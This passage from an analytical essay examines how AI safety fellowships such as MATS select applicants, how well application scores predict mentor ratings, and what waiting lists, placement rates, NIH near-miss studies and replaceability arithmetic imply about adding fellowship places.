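| Tenth by score | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by a mentor | 19.0% | 6.8% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 28.3% | 16.4% | 26.4% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 37.9% |

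Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest, but in the accompanying text MATS describes the rate in the lowest tenths as near zero. It recommends automatically rejecting everyone below about the 30th to 40th percentile, "without dropping anyone who had a real chance". That cutoff would have removed 32 or 33 of the 130 people in this group whom mentors ranked, about a quarter. MATS repeats the recommendation in its overview as one of the clearest lessons for the next cohort.

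MATS also writes that mentors ranked 60% to 70% of the top tenth of the whole empirical pool. That is impossible, because they ranked only 97 people in the top fifth, and even if all 97 had been in the top tenth, the rate would have been about 57%. The size of the group that reached the mentors also varies, from 791 in some analyses to 638 in MATS's stage-by-stage count, about 604 in its summary and 575 in the table above. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because the 791 includes anyone on the empirical track who applied to any stream, but MATS doesn't reconcile the numbers.

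The tables are more trustworthy than the text around them. For example, the figures for the five quintiles add up exactly to the 791 people who reached mentors and the 147 whom mentors ranked. The technical notes mention CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably wrote at least some of the commentary.

### Do applications predict performance?

Mentors can also pick the wrong people. They rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. These ratings make it possible to check the mentors' choices for the three cohorts before summer 2026. MATS had no ratings for the summer 2026 cohort when it ran the analyses in May.

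The clearest result is that scores on CodeSignal, the programming test, predicted who got in but did not predict higher ratings from mentors among the fellows. Across the three cohorts, the AUCs for admission were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, while the correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* calls this a robust finding and treats it as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight.

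A rejected applicant with a weak coding score might therefore have done as well as the people who got in, but the ratings cover only fellows, who had already passed the selection. This is range restriction, which shrinks a correlation by leaving out the people who would have shown it most clearly. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that a student effective altruism group similarly found no correlation between its application scores and how involved its fellows later became. One commenter compared this with professional basketball, where height has little to do with how much a player earns, although teams are right to prefer tall players.

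Selecting people by a score can greatly weaken the correlation between that score and ability among those admitted. If the correlation were 0.5 among all applicants and a program simply took the top 5.7% by score, it would be only about 0.21 among the people admitted. Across MATS's three cohorts, the average correlation for the coding test was about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so even 0.21 looks too high. But MATS also considered other things, which can lower the correlation further, because a fellow who got in with a weak coding score usually had some other strength. The results are good evidence that the test doesn't help to rank fellows, but weaker evidence that it was useless for rejecting applicants.

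MATS also tried to predict the ratings from several parts of the application at once, including education, background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the share of the variation in ratings that these explained. Some of that share comes from overfitting, because a model with enough inputs will match some of the random variation in a small group even if the inputs are irrelevant. The fourth column shows the share that random numbers would explain on average, with about five inputs for the earliest cohort and nine for the later two.

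| Cohort | Fellows | Share of variation explained | Expected from random numbers | After a standard correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 14% | about 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 17% | about 12% |

The applications had no measurable predictive value in one cohort and modest predictive value in the other two. MATS writes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, but its own figures are higher for two of the three cohorts. The numbers of fellows are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 and 58 for the two earlier cohorts instead of 57 and 67.

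The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single common factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four kinds of rating, compared with about 25% if the four were unrelated. MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone affects every specific judgment. Fellows who are good at one thing may also really be good at the others, and the ratings alone can't separate these explanations. But if mentors mostly record how much they liked working with someone, the ratings contain a lot of noise, and no application could predict them well. For example, if half of the variation in the ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 between application scores and performance would show up as 0.35.

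Human reviewers seem to have done better than automated counts. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in two cohorts, while a language model's count of the skills on each resume explained 5% and 6%, barely more than random numbers would. The count is only one part of the summer 2026 score, and MATS hasn't tested the full score on earlier cohorts.

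The only outside check on the full score used a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI set for applicants to their joint stream. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports almost no correlation (0.05) among the 87 people who took it. Range restriction is severe here too, since these 87 had already passed several stages. Other streams' rankings in the same data are more informative about rejected people. The joint stream turned down 80 applicants after the test, and other streams ranked about 23 of them.

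MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications did predict which fellows would later publish, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. MATS warns that these figures are probably too optimistic, and it may be understating the problem. In the largest cohort, 13 of 87 fellows had published. A model given nine random inputs would reach an AUC of about 0.75 in a cohort like that, and the reported figure was 0.753.

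### How many strong people an imperfect process misses

The table uses invented but plausible numbers to show what this much uncertainty would mean, with results for two strengths of correlation between applicants' selection scores and their true ability. In this example, ability follows a bell curve, and MATS's whole selection process, including the mentors' judgment, amounts to one score that also follows a bell curve. The program admits the top 5.7%, and the next 5.7% are the runners-up. Ability is in standard deviations above the average applicant, and someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of the pool.

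| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability of the people admitted | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Average ability of the runners-up | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a random runner-up is better than a random admitted person | 40% | 29% |
| Share of the ablest 5.7% who get in | 26% | 51% |

With a correlation of 0.5, about 94 of the 126 most able applicants would be rejected. Even with a correlation of 0.8, which would be unusually high for a selection process, about half of them would still be rejected.

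The rejected group as a whole would still be unimpressive, because those 94 people would be among 2,077 whose average ability would be slightly below that of the whole pool. A second program that picked at random from everyone MATS rejected would do badly. If it took the runners-up instead, its fellows would be a bit weaker than MATS's on average, but many would be better than some of the people MATS admitted.

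The true correlation is unknown, but a value between 0.5 and 0.8 seems reasonable for the selection process as a whole. After correction for overfitting, the human reviewers' scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with mentors' ratings. Correcting for range restriction could raise that to about 0.7 if MATS had selected purely on those scores, and by less if it hadn't. Correcting for noise in the ratings would raise it further. These estimates rest on fewer than 90 fellows in each cohort.

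If a few researchers are many times as productive as the rest, the loss from missing the best people is larger than these averages suggest.

### The people on the waiting list

MATS made offers to 126 people and put 63 more on a waiting list. Mentors had already reviewed those 63 and were willing to supervise them, so the waiting list is the most direct evidence that the program turned away applicants it could have used.

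Good candidates seem to have been much more likely to miss out on an offer in the theory track than in technical governance. By MATS's count, mentors ranked 75 people who had chosen theory, and 36 of them got offers. In technical governance, 20 of the 25 ranked applicants did. Some people may be in both counts.

These 63 waitlisted applicants may not have been as good as the people who got in, because streams generally made offers to the people at the top of their lists. A mentor may add a few names they are less keen on in case their favorites go elsewhere. Also, one stream ranked 24 people while several ranked only five, so an applicant's chance of counting as "ranked" depended partly on how many people the mentors they chose tended to rank.

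On the other hand, 63 may undercount the suitable people who missed out. Another 330 applicants received some interest from a stream but were not ranked, and a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank a fifteenth candidate, even a good one. Mentors also ranked a larger share of returning applicants than of first-timers, so some people MATS had rejected were good enough when they reapplied, though they may have improved in the meantime.

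Smaller programs report the same mixture. *Lateral workshop applications* describes selection for a three-day workshop for experienced professionals, which drew more than 700 applications. Even after enlarging the workshop, the organizers turned away some top candidates for lack of room, and they expected that they had misread a handful of applications. But most of those rejected hadn't absorbed the AI safety field's priorities, which Jacob, one of the organizers, thought they could learn fairly quickly. This suggests that many rejected professionals are competent but not yet ready, and neither an admission score nor a waiting list would identify them.

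### Passing near misses to other programs

CalEA, the forum user whose post sorted fellowships by level, proposed in 2026 that programs should distinguish four kinds of rejected applicant:

- Near misses would have been a good fit, but the program had no room for them.
- Some people need more skills or background, and should take a course or a less advanced fellowship first.
- Long shots might not be a good fit even with more training.
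- Some people are in the wrong stream. They may be applying for technical research when governance would suit them better, or they may be ready for a job.

CalEA didn't estimate how common each kind is. In MATS's data, the 63 people on the waiting list are near misses by definition, and many of the 212 below the minimum standard are probably long shots. The records don't show which kind each of the 1,802 in between is.

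Most programs send every rejected applicant much the same letter, typically with advice to apply again, but a few distinguish among them. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter, and SPAR sends a separate one to applicants in its top 10%. The Horizon Career Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists of promising people.

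*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that someone who almost got into one fellowship could go straight to an interview at another, and that programs could share a database of strong applicants they had to turn down. It argues that programs lose many promising candidates for fairly random reasons, and the figures above support this claim.

*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (Kane, 2026) proposes that programs write letters of recommendation for strong applicants they reject. Each letter would list the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the program couldn't take them and include their answers, so that another program could review them faster. Several fellowships rejected Kane before MATS accepted the application, and Kane later gave the opening spotlight talk at the MATS symposium with a co-author. Several of the rejections included praise that sounded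 hollow. A program that had to write a specific letter would praise only applicants it thought deserved it. Kane thinks only the big programs, such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship, could make these letters the norm.

CalEA doubts that programs trust each other's judgment enough, and notes that staff are already short of time. Applicants also tailor their answers to each program, so an application written for one may not show whether the person suits another.

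Sharing judgments could also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a very strong applicant has a 26% chance of getting into each of three similar programs, as in the example above. The chance of at least one offer is 59% if the programs make unrelated mistakes, but only 26% if all three rely on a single assessment. Real programs read similar resumes and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from separate reviews is smaller than this. A shared database that recorded rejections would reduce it further. Letters of recommendation are safer because they report only favorable judgments, but if they became common, the lack of one might count against an applicant.

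A program can also, on its own, help the applicants it narrowly rejects. The Yale group suggested guaranteeing a later place to every applicant above a certain standard. If MATS did this for its whole waiting list, about half the places in a cohort of 120 would be taken before applications opened.

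## What happened when programs added places

If MATS turned away as many capable people as its waiting list suggests, it should be able to add places without getting noticeably weaker fellows. If returns were falling fast, fellows from larger cohorts should do worse than those from smaller ones. Several programs have grown enough since 2024 to allow a rough check of both predictions.

### How much the programs grew

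MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for winter 2024–25, 1,454 for summer 2025, 1,296 for winter 2026 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Each winter round drew fewer applications than the summer before it. From winter 2024–25 to summer 2026, applications grew 2.5-fold, while the number of fellows rose by just over half, from 77 to a planned 120.

In 2026 MATS also went from two cohorts a year to three to expand capacity. Its first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December. MATS doesn't seem to have published the size of that cohort. The previous winter's cohort probably had 80 to 90 fellows, because MATS counted 446 fellows in its call for summer applications and 527 alumni in its call for autumn applications. If the autumn cohort was about as large as the winter one, MATS took in roughly 290 people in 2026, compared with 175 in 2025.

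Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. It now hosts about 25 fellows at a time, so the 38 may cover more than one round. Its organizers guess that places have kept pace with interest and that the weakest fellow they admit is about as good as before.

Anthropic's program grew the fastest. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025, and more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. The program is now shorter and runs several times a year. According to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), it has also expanded from AI safety into five areas, including reinforcement learning and the economics of AI, so some of the newer places may not be in AI safety.

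The largest expansions are too recent to judge, because MATS's published ratings stop at winter 2026. The evidence on MATS therefore covers growth up to about 100 fellows per cohort.

### Mentor ratings at MATS

MATS averages the mentor's four ratings of each fellow into a score out of 10. The ratings in this table come from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* The last column combines the publication rates that MATS gives separately for fellows who stopped after the main program and fellows who stayed for the extension.

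| Cohort | Number of ratings | Average rating | Rated 8 or more | Published at least once by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 76% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 60% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 14% |

MATS calls the ratings "remarkably stable" and sees no clear jump in quality. The ratings show no clear drop either. Growth did no visible harm when each cohort is compared with the one from the same season a year earlier. The average rose by 0.18 points from one winter to the next and fell by only 0.04 from one summer to the next, although the later cohort was larger both times. Both winter cohorts were smaller and did better than both summer cohorts, which might suggest that quality falls with size, but the same-season comparisons don't clearly support that.

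The share of fellows rated 8 or more varied more. MATS describes it as around 25% to 35%, but its figures range from 22% to 40%. The 18-point rise from the first cohort to the last is more than chance would usually produce. Still, these figures don't show the consistent rise in ratings that Kidd described to Habryka, though Kidd may have been including earlier cohorts.

The average rating also changes little with the quality of the last people admitted. In the earlier bell-curve example, with a correlation of 0.5, the people admitted had an average ability of 1.0 and the runners-up 0.7. If the program doubled its cohort by taking all the runners-up, the average would fall only to 0.85. Luck alone can make the average ratings of two cohorts of about 90 differ by 0.3 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. So MATS could have doubled a cohort with clearly weaker people, and the average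 rating might not have shown it.

The raters changed too, as Habryka pointed out to Kidd, so the cohorts' ratings may reflect different standards. Mentors also had fewer fellows each as the program grew. If the extra attention helped the fellows do better, it could have hidden a decline in the quality of the people MATS admitted.

MATS was changing its selection methods in the same period. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2025, and MATS added some central review for winter 2026. The share of applicants with a doctoral-level education also rose, from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. MATS reports a drop to 8% for summer 2026, but the percentages for that round add up to only 75%, so it probably recorded education differently. A program that adds places while its applicants improve may keep a standard it would have had to lower with the old applicants.

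MATS can't fill the gap with its scores for the research plans that fellows write midway through the program, because it changed its scoring system. The average score was 78.3 in winter 2024–25 and 79.8 in summer 2025, then 2.8 in winter 2026 under the new system.

Older cohorts have had more time to publish, which explains most of the fall in the share of fellows who had published by May 2026, from 76% for summer 2024 to 14% for winter 2026. The summer 2024 fellows had had about two years, and the winter 2026 fellows about six months. The smaller winter 2023–24 cohort had the most time, but only about 65% of its fellows had published, a lower share than in the next two cohorts. This is mild evidence that fellows didn't get worse as the program grew past 63 people. A better measure would count only the papers that each cohort published within a year of finishing.

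### What became of the fellows

MATS's best-known figure is that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In December 2026, MATS reported 75% for those who finished before 2026, so adding the two 2025 cohorts seems to have lowered the share. If 446 people finished before 2026 and 175 of them were in the 2025 cohorts, the other 271 finished earlier, and about 217 of those (80%) would work in the field. About 335 of all 446 (75%) would work in the field, which leaves about 118 of the 175 newer alumni, or roughly two thirds.

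Two thirds is well below 80%, but the newer fellows aren't necessarily weaker. They have had less time to find jobs, and some will have gone back to their degrees. Some of the older alumni may also have left the field since MATS calculated the 80%, in which case the true share for the newer fellows is above two thirds. But the two-thirds figure could also be too high, because an extension can last a year and some people from summer 2025 may have counted as working in the field while MATS was still paying them.

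"Working in AI safety" also covers very different situations. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs, 78% of respondents worked on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But only 49% had jobs or internships, and the other 29% did independent research. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of the extension's 36 participants were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third of the group were independent researchers, while 6%, or about two people, worked at technical safety organizations. As of December 2024, 17% had not found a job. MATS had already selected these people twice, once for the program and once for the extension.

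Anthropic's figures also fell as its program grew. Anthropic said that over 80% of its first cohort produced papers and more than 40% joined the company full-time. It now reports that over 65% of all participants have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined. Part of the decline in publishing must come from recent fellows who haven't finished their papers. Rumage puts the share who received a full-time offer at 25% to 50%, depending on the cohort.

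If the first cohort had 15 people, a 40% hiring rate would mean six hires, compared with perhaps 70 across the whole program so far. The hiring rate fell by only about an eighth while the number of fellows rose more than tenfold. However, Anthropic was also growing fast and may simply have had more jobs to fill.

The only data from outside the programs is the LinkedIn dataset that also showed how many people do a second fellowship. In it, about the same share of people had stayed in AI safety as MATS reports for its own alumni. About 4.5%, or 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. These numbers give MATS's claims some support, but the compiler produced them quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of AI safety work, and called them directional. One reader was very surprised that such a high share had stayed in the field.

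### Why placement rates overstate what a fellowship does

A program's effect depends on where its fellows would have gone without it. A program that places 80 of every 100 fellows in AI safety work adds 20 people if 60 would have found such work anyway, and five if 75 would have.

The alumni surveys were also voluntary. Only 72 people answered the 2024 survey, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni in all. About 56 of the 72 worked on alignment. The true share of alumni working on alignment was 36% if none of the 85 who didn't answer did such work, and 90% if all of them did. Either extreme is very unlikely, but the range of possible shares is still wide. MATS later began looking up where each alumnus works, which should make its newer figures more reliable.

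The results MATS published from a later survey, from 2025, probably contain a coding error, so they aren't much use for comparing cohorts. They list all 18 respondents from one 2025 extension group as working at a frontier AI company, and 94% of the same people as working at an AI safety organization. MATS's own commentary gives 50% to 80% for AI safety organizations across cohorts.

Many fellows had also decided to work in AI safety before they applied. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Of the 218 MATS fellows and alumni in the LinkedIn data, 33 had already done another fellowship. People this committed would often have kept trying until they found a way into the field.

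Selection adds to the problem. The more selective a program becomes, the better its alumni will look, even if it teaches them nothing.

When MATS asked alumni what difference it had made, 78% of respondents in 2024 said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure combines two answers, and "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Only 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 8% said it had made the quality much higher. Some reported harms. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the field.

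The case for a large effect is strongest for the 10% or so of MATS alumni who have co-founded startups in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Such an organization employs many people, so a few cases like this could outweigh everything MATS did for its average fellow. But the quote is one founder's judgment in a MATS advertisement, and it doesn't show whether MATS would get more founders by admitting another 50 fellows.

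### What studies of grant applicants found

Researchers who study science funding avoid some of these problems by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Funders often score applications and fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out, so the two groups should be almost equally good. If they later do differently, the award is the likely cause.

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method in 2011 on the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, which support new PhDs while they train under an established scientist. They found that a fellowship increased the number of papers a recipient published over the next five years by about 20%. Fellows also later won more grant money than applicants who had just missed out.

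Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, doubt that the method works for these fellowships. After reviewers score the applications, NIH staff read them and weigh other things, such as how well a project fits their institute's priorities. Between 1996 and 2008, about one application in eight got a decision that didn't follow the order of the scores, and in some funding rounds it was one in five. If staff funded people with worse scores because they saw promise in them, the people on the two sides of the line would differ in more than whether they got the award.

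Heggeness and colleagues instead matched fellowship winners with rejected applicants to the same NIH institute who had similar scores and backgrounds. The main outcome was whether someone later won an NIH research project grant, a sign that they had stayed in research.

| Comparison of winners and rejected applicants | Extra chance of a later research project grant |
|---|---|
| All applicants, no matching | 13.0 points (25.6% against 12.6%) |
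| Only applicants with competitive scores, no matching | 10.1 points (26.6% against 16.5%) |
| Matched applicants, main estimates | 4.0 to 6.3 points |

At least half of the original gap therefore came from who won the fellowships rather than from the fellowships themselves. In a stricter variant, the researchers grouped people by institute and year, then matched on the review score alone. The effect fell to 1.5 points, which could be chance. Matching can also miss differences that nobody recorded. However, Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found that reviewers' scores predicted later success better than the staff's own choices did, so the staff probably weren't spotting promising people the reviewers had missed.

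Even the simple comparison in the first row of this table can't be made for MATS's 80%, because MATS hasn't published how many rejected applicants now work in AI safety. The NIH results suggest that, if it did, the simple gap between participants and rejected applicants would be perhaps two or three times the true effect.

Like MATS, the NIH fellowship supports people early in their careers and gives them a mentor. It lasts about two years instead of twelve weeks and costs about $120,000, roughly three times as much as a MATS place. These differences suggest a smaller effect for MATS. But rejected NIH applicants often stay on as postdocs, paid from their mentor's grant, so they lose little training. Applicants MATS rejects may have no mentor in the field, so a place could make more difference to them.

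### What happens to people who just miss

Losing an award may also change what people do next. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won the NIH's main research grant with 623 who narrowly lost. All of them had applied between 1990 and 2005. The two groups looked the same beforehand on everything the researchers measured. The winners got an average of $1.3 million over five years.

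Near misses were more likely to leave the NIH system. A year later, 11.2% fewer of them were active in it, and a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from it for the following ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. Those who stayed published about as many papers per person as the winners, but their papers were more often highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

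One explanation is that failure drove out the weaker scientists and left a stronger group. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed enough winners to match the number of near misses who had left. They chose those who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, to make the remaining winners look as good as possible. The near misses were still ahead. The researchers concluded that the setback itself improved some people's work, perhaps because they tried harder, though they couldn't identify how. They also estimated the effect directly from the cutoff, and the result was in the same direction but only just statistically significant.

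The two effects roughly cancel. If 12% of the near misses left, and the rest wrote as many papers as the winners but with 21% more hits per paper, the near misses as a group produced 0.88 × 1.21 = 1.06 times as many highly cited papers as the winners. This rough arithmetic suggests that the grants added no highly cited papers at the cutoff. The researchers say that citations are an imperfect measure of value and that they can't tell whether the result holds for people who missed by more.

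The result carries over to AI safety less well than the fellowship studies do. The NIH applicants had finished years of training and could apply for their own grants, and many won other NIH money within ten years. Students whom MATS turns away have invested far less in the field and have well-paid alternatives, so a larger share of them might leave. But the near misses who came back show that people can still contribute after a rejection.

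*The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners of Russian grants for young medical researchers with rejected applicants and found that the grants had no effect on publications or citations. Pooling these results with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small positive effect. The paper attributed this effect to the winners having published more beforehand, and argued that they would have kept improving without the grants.

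In these studies, the effect of an award on people near the cutoff ranged from none to modest. None found anything close to the gap between 80% and zero that readers may imagine when they see an 80% placement rate. But all of the studies cover medical research funding, where rejected applicants have many other laboratories to go to.

### How a fellowship could study its own near misses

MATS sometimes admits people late, from its waiting list or when new donations arrive. To see how good these last admits were, it could compare their mentor ratings with those of the fellows it chose first, ideally under the same mentor. If the late additions did nearly as well, adding places would look like a good idea. MATS already collects the necessary data, although it would take several cohorts to get enough people.

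The second comparison would estimate what a place does for the person who gets it. MATS could compare the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the people whom the same streams ranked just above them and who received offers. Two years later, it would look up where both groups work and what they have published. The offer group should include people who turned their offers down, because those who accept may differ from those who don't. Anyone who later got a place from the waiting list would need separate treatment.

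Some of the waitlisted people will have gone to Astra or Anthropic instead, so the comparison would understate the benefit of MATS over no fellowship. But it would give a good estimate of what one more MATS place adds, because the person who gets that place has the same alternatives.

One cohort is too small for a precise answer. With 63 people in each group and a placement rate of 80% among those with offers, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. The next table shows how many people MATS would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

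| Placed with an offer | Placed without one | People needed in each group | Cohorts needed, at 63 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | about 80 | 2 |
| 80% | 65% | about 135 | 3 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,100 | 18 |

MATS could therefore find out from one year's intake whether it has a large effect. If the effect is as small as the NIH fellowship's, MATS would need six years of cohorts, or would have to pool data on its narrowly rejected applicants with data from other programs.

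A lottery would be more convincing. Streams often have two or three candidates whom mentors can barely tell apart, and MATS could choose among them at random and follow all of them. Those admitted and those turned down would then differ only by chance, which avoids the problem Heggeness and colleagues found at the NIH. Mentors might object to any random choice, though they would be giving up little if they had no clear preference among the candidates.

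No AI safety fellowship seems to have published a comparison of either kind. MATS's 31 analyses cover later performance only for people it admitted. But MATS has application records going back to summer 2024, with a code for each person that links their applications across rounds. The people it narrowly rejected that summer have now had more than two years to find work in the field, and MATS could probably find most of them through public profiles, as it does its alumni.

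## What one more applicant, one more place and one more mentor add

One more fellowship place can add 60 times as much value as one more applicant. A calculation in invented units shows how both values, and the value of one more mentor, depend on what people would do without a fellowship.

Suppose a fellowship has a fixed number of places, and a new applicant has a 5% chance of getting in. The applicant would do AI safety work worth 10 units in the fellowship, or 2 units over the same period without it. If they get in, they displace someone who would have produced 8 units in the fellowship and 2 without it.

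value of one more applicant = chance of acceptance × [(entrant's value in the place − entrant's value outside it) − (displaced person's value in the place − displaced person's value outside it)]

With these numbers, the value is 0.05 × [(10 − 2) − (8 − 2)] = 0.1.

One more place lets in the person worth 8 units and displaces nobody, so it adds 8 − 2 = 6. MATS planned for 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026. At that ratio, one more mentor adds 1.2 × 6 = 7.2, minus the value of the research the mentor gives up. A place costs far more than an application, so these figures don't show which is the better use of money.

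### How the replaceability argument changed

The formula comes from a long debate about "replaceability", the idea that someone who takes a job achieves less than they seem to, because another person would otherwise have done it. 80,000 Hours popularized the idea among effective altruists in the early 2010s. One of its examples was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 extra lives, since another surgeon would probably have performed many of them.

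In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference*, Benjamin Todd (2012) argues that comparing a worker only with their replacement is too simple. He contrasts this "Simple Analysis" with a "Sophisticated Analysis" that also follows the replacement to the job they would take instead, the person they displace there, and so on. On the simple analysis, our entrant adds 10 − 8 = 2 once accepted. The full formula gives the same answer only because both people would do equally useful work outside the fellowship.

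The simple version of the argument is the one that spread. In July 2015, Todd wrote in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* that the organization had sometimes implied that a person's direct impact in a job was close to zero. He apologized because he feared this had put people off jobs at high-impact organizations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He pointed out that an employer may have nobody else to hire, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and a displaced candidate can do good work elsewhere. The table shows how much each of these factors can change the result.

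| Assumption changed | One more applicant adds | One more place adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 6 |
| Displaced person would do work worth 6 outside | 0.30 | 2 |
| Both people would do work worth 6 outside | 0.10 | 2 |
| Program adds a place for half of the strong newcomers it accepts | 0.25 | 6 |
| Program always adds a place for them | 0.40 | 6 |
| Entrant is worth 30 in the place | 1.10 | 6 |
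| Entrant is worth 30 and has a 50% chance of getting in | 11.00 | 6 |
| Entrant would do work worth 5 outside | −0.05 | 6 |

The entrant's ability matters most. Even if the displaced person loses nothing, an ordinary entrant adds only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. A much stronger entrant is not limited to this amount and is also more likely to get in. In the last row, the field loses a little because the newcomer gains less from the place than the displaced person would have.

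### How much better an entrant can be

In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), Rob Wiblin simulated hiring rounds of different sizes. When applicants' productivity followed a bell curve, the best two candidates in a large pool differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations. He also tried a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times as productive as the rest, as with academic citations. The gap between the best two then grew as more people applied, so a long queue can make the best applicant harder to replace.

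Wiblin's main result is about hiring one person. In his log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the best two, and it would be even smaller at the cutoff of a program with 120 places. But a newcomer who gets in can rank anywhere above the cutoff, while the person they displace would have barely made it.

If ability is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, and a program admits exactly the best 5.7% of applicants, the average person admitted is worth about 1.7 times as much as the last. If the last is worth 8, a typical successful newcomer would be worth about 13 instead of 10, and one more applicant would add about 0.25. Imperfect selection would shrink the gap between the average and the last person admitted, as Wiblin also found when he added measurement error to his model.

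He was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He also noted that applicants may vary less in ability than the whole population, because people who would do badly rarely apply and the most able look for senior positions.

Founders are the clearest candidates for the entrants with the most impact. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 20% of respondents reported some impact that the standard questions didn't cover, and several had started research organizations. One was Timaeus, although the person who reported it found MATS's influence on it very hard to judge.

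### Where the displaced person goes

In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd said that two effects tend to balance. If somebody else would have taken your job, you free them to do something useful, and if nobody would have, everything you do in the job is extra. Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, objected that this fails when there are too few good roles. If there were only 100 and you took the last, the person you displaced would have nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this could happen, but noted that they could still take an ordinary job and donate part of their salary.

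Junior researchers in AI safety may well be in the situation Koehler described, since employers say they lack the senior staff to take on more of them. Another program may accept the displaced person, but that helps less than it seems to if the other program is also full. *Replaceability with differing priorities* calls the sequence of moves a displacement chain and adds up the gains along it:

total gain = (you in job P − A in job P) + (A in job R − C in job R) + (C in job S − D in job S) + …

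Suppose our entrant displaces A, who moves to a second fellowship and does work worth 6 there. A displaces C, who would have done work worth 5 in that fellowship and now does work worth 2 outside. The total gain is (10 − 8) + (6 − 5) = 3. If A had taken an empty place instead, the gain would have been 6. The displaced person's new position therefore adds the most when nobody else would have taken it. Some fellowships do report unfilled places.

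Chains can also occur within a single program. Of the 108 people who accepted MATS places for summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower. An applicant who loses a place with a favorite mentor may then take someone else's place in a lower-ranked stream.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done without a place, and they could give several answers. Of these fellows, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. These answers are compatible with a low outside value like 2, but the matched comparison of NIH fellowship applicants suggests a higher one. In that comparison, roughly four fifths of the winners' later success would have happened without the fellowship, which corresponds to an outside value of 6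 or more for someone worth 8.

If that were true in AI safety, a place would add about 2 instead of 6. An applicant wouldn't necessarily become more valuable, because the newcomer would probably have good alternatives too.

The displaced person could also do harm elsewhere. A commenter on *Hiring*, a post about people who don't apply for jobs, worried that a runner-up might work on making AI more capable instead. If that work were worth −5 to the field, the newcomer's acceptance would change the total by (10 − 2) − (8 + 5) = −5. MATS estimates that only about 2% of its alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies, which makes this less of a worry, though rejected applicants may differ from alumni.

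### Whether programs add places for strong applicants

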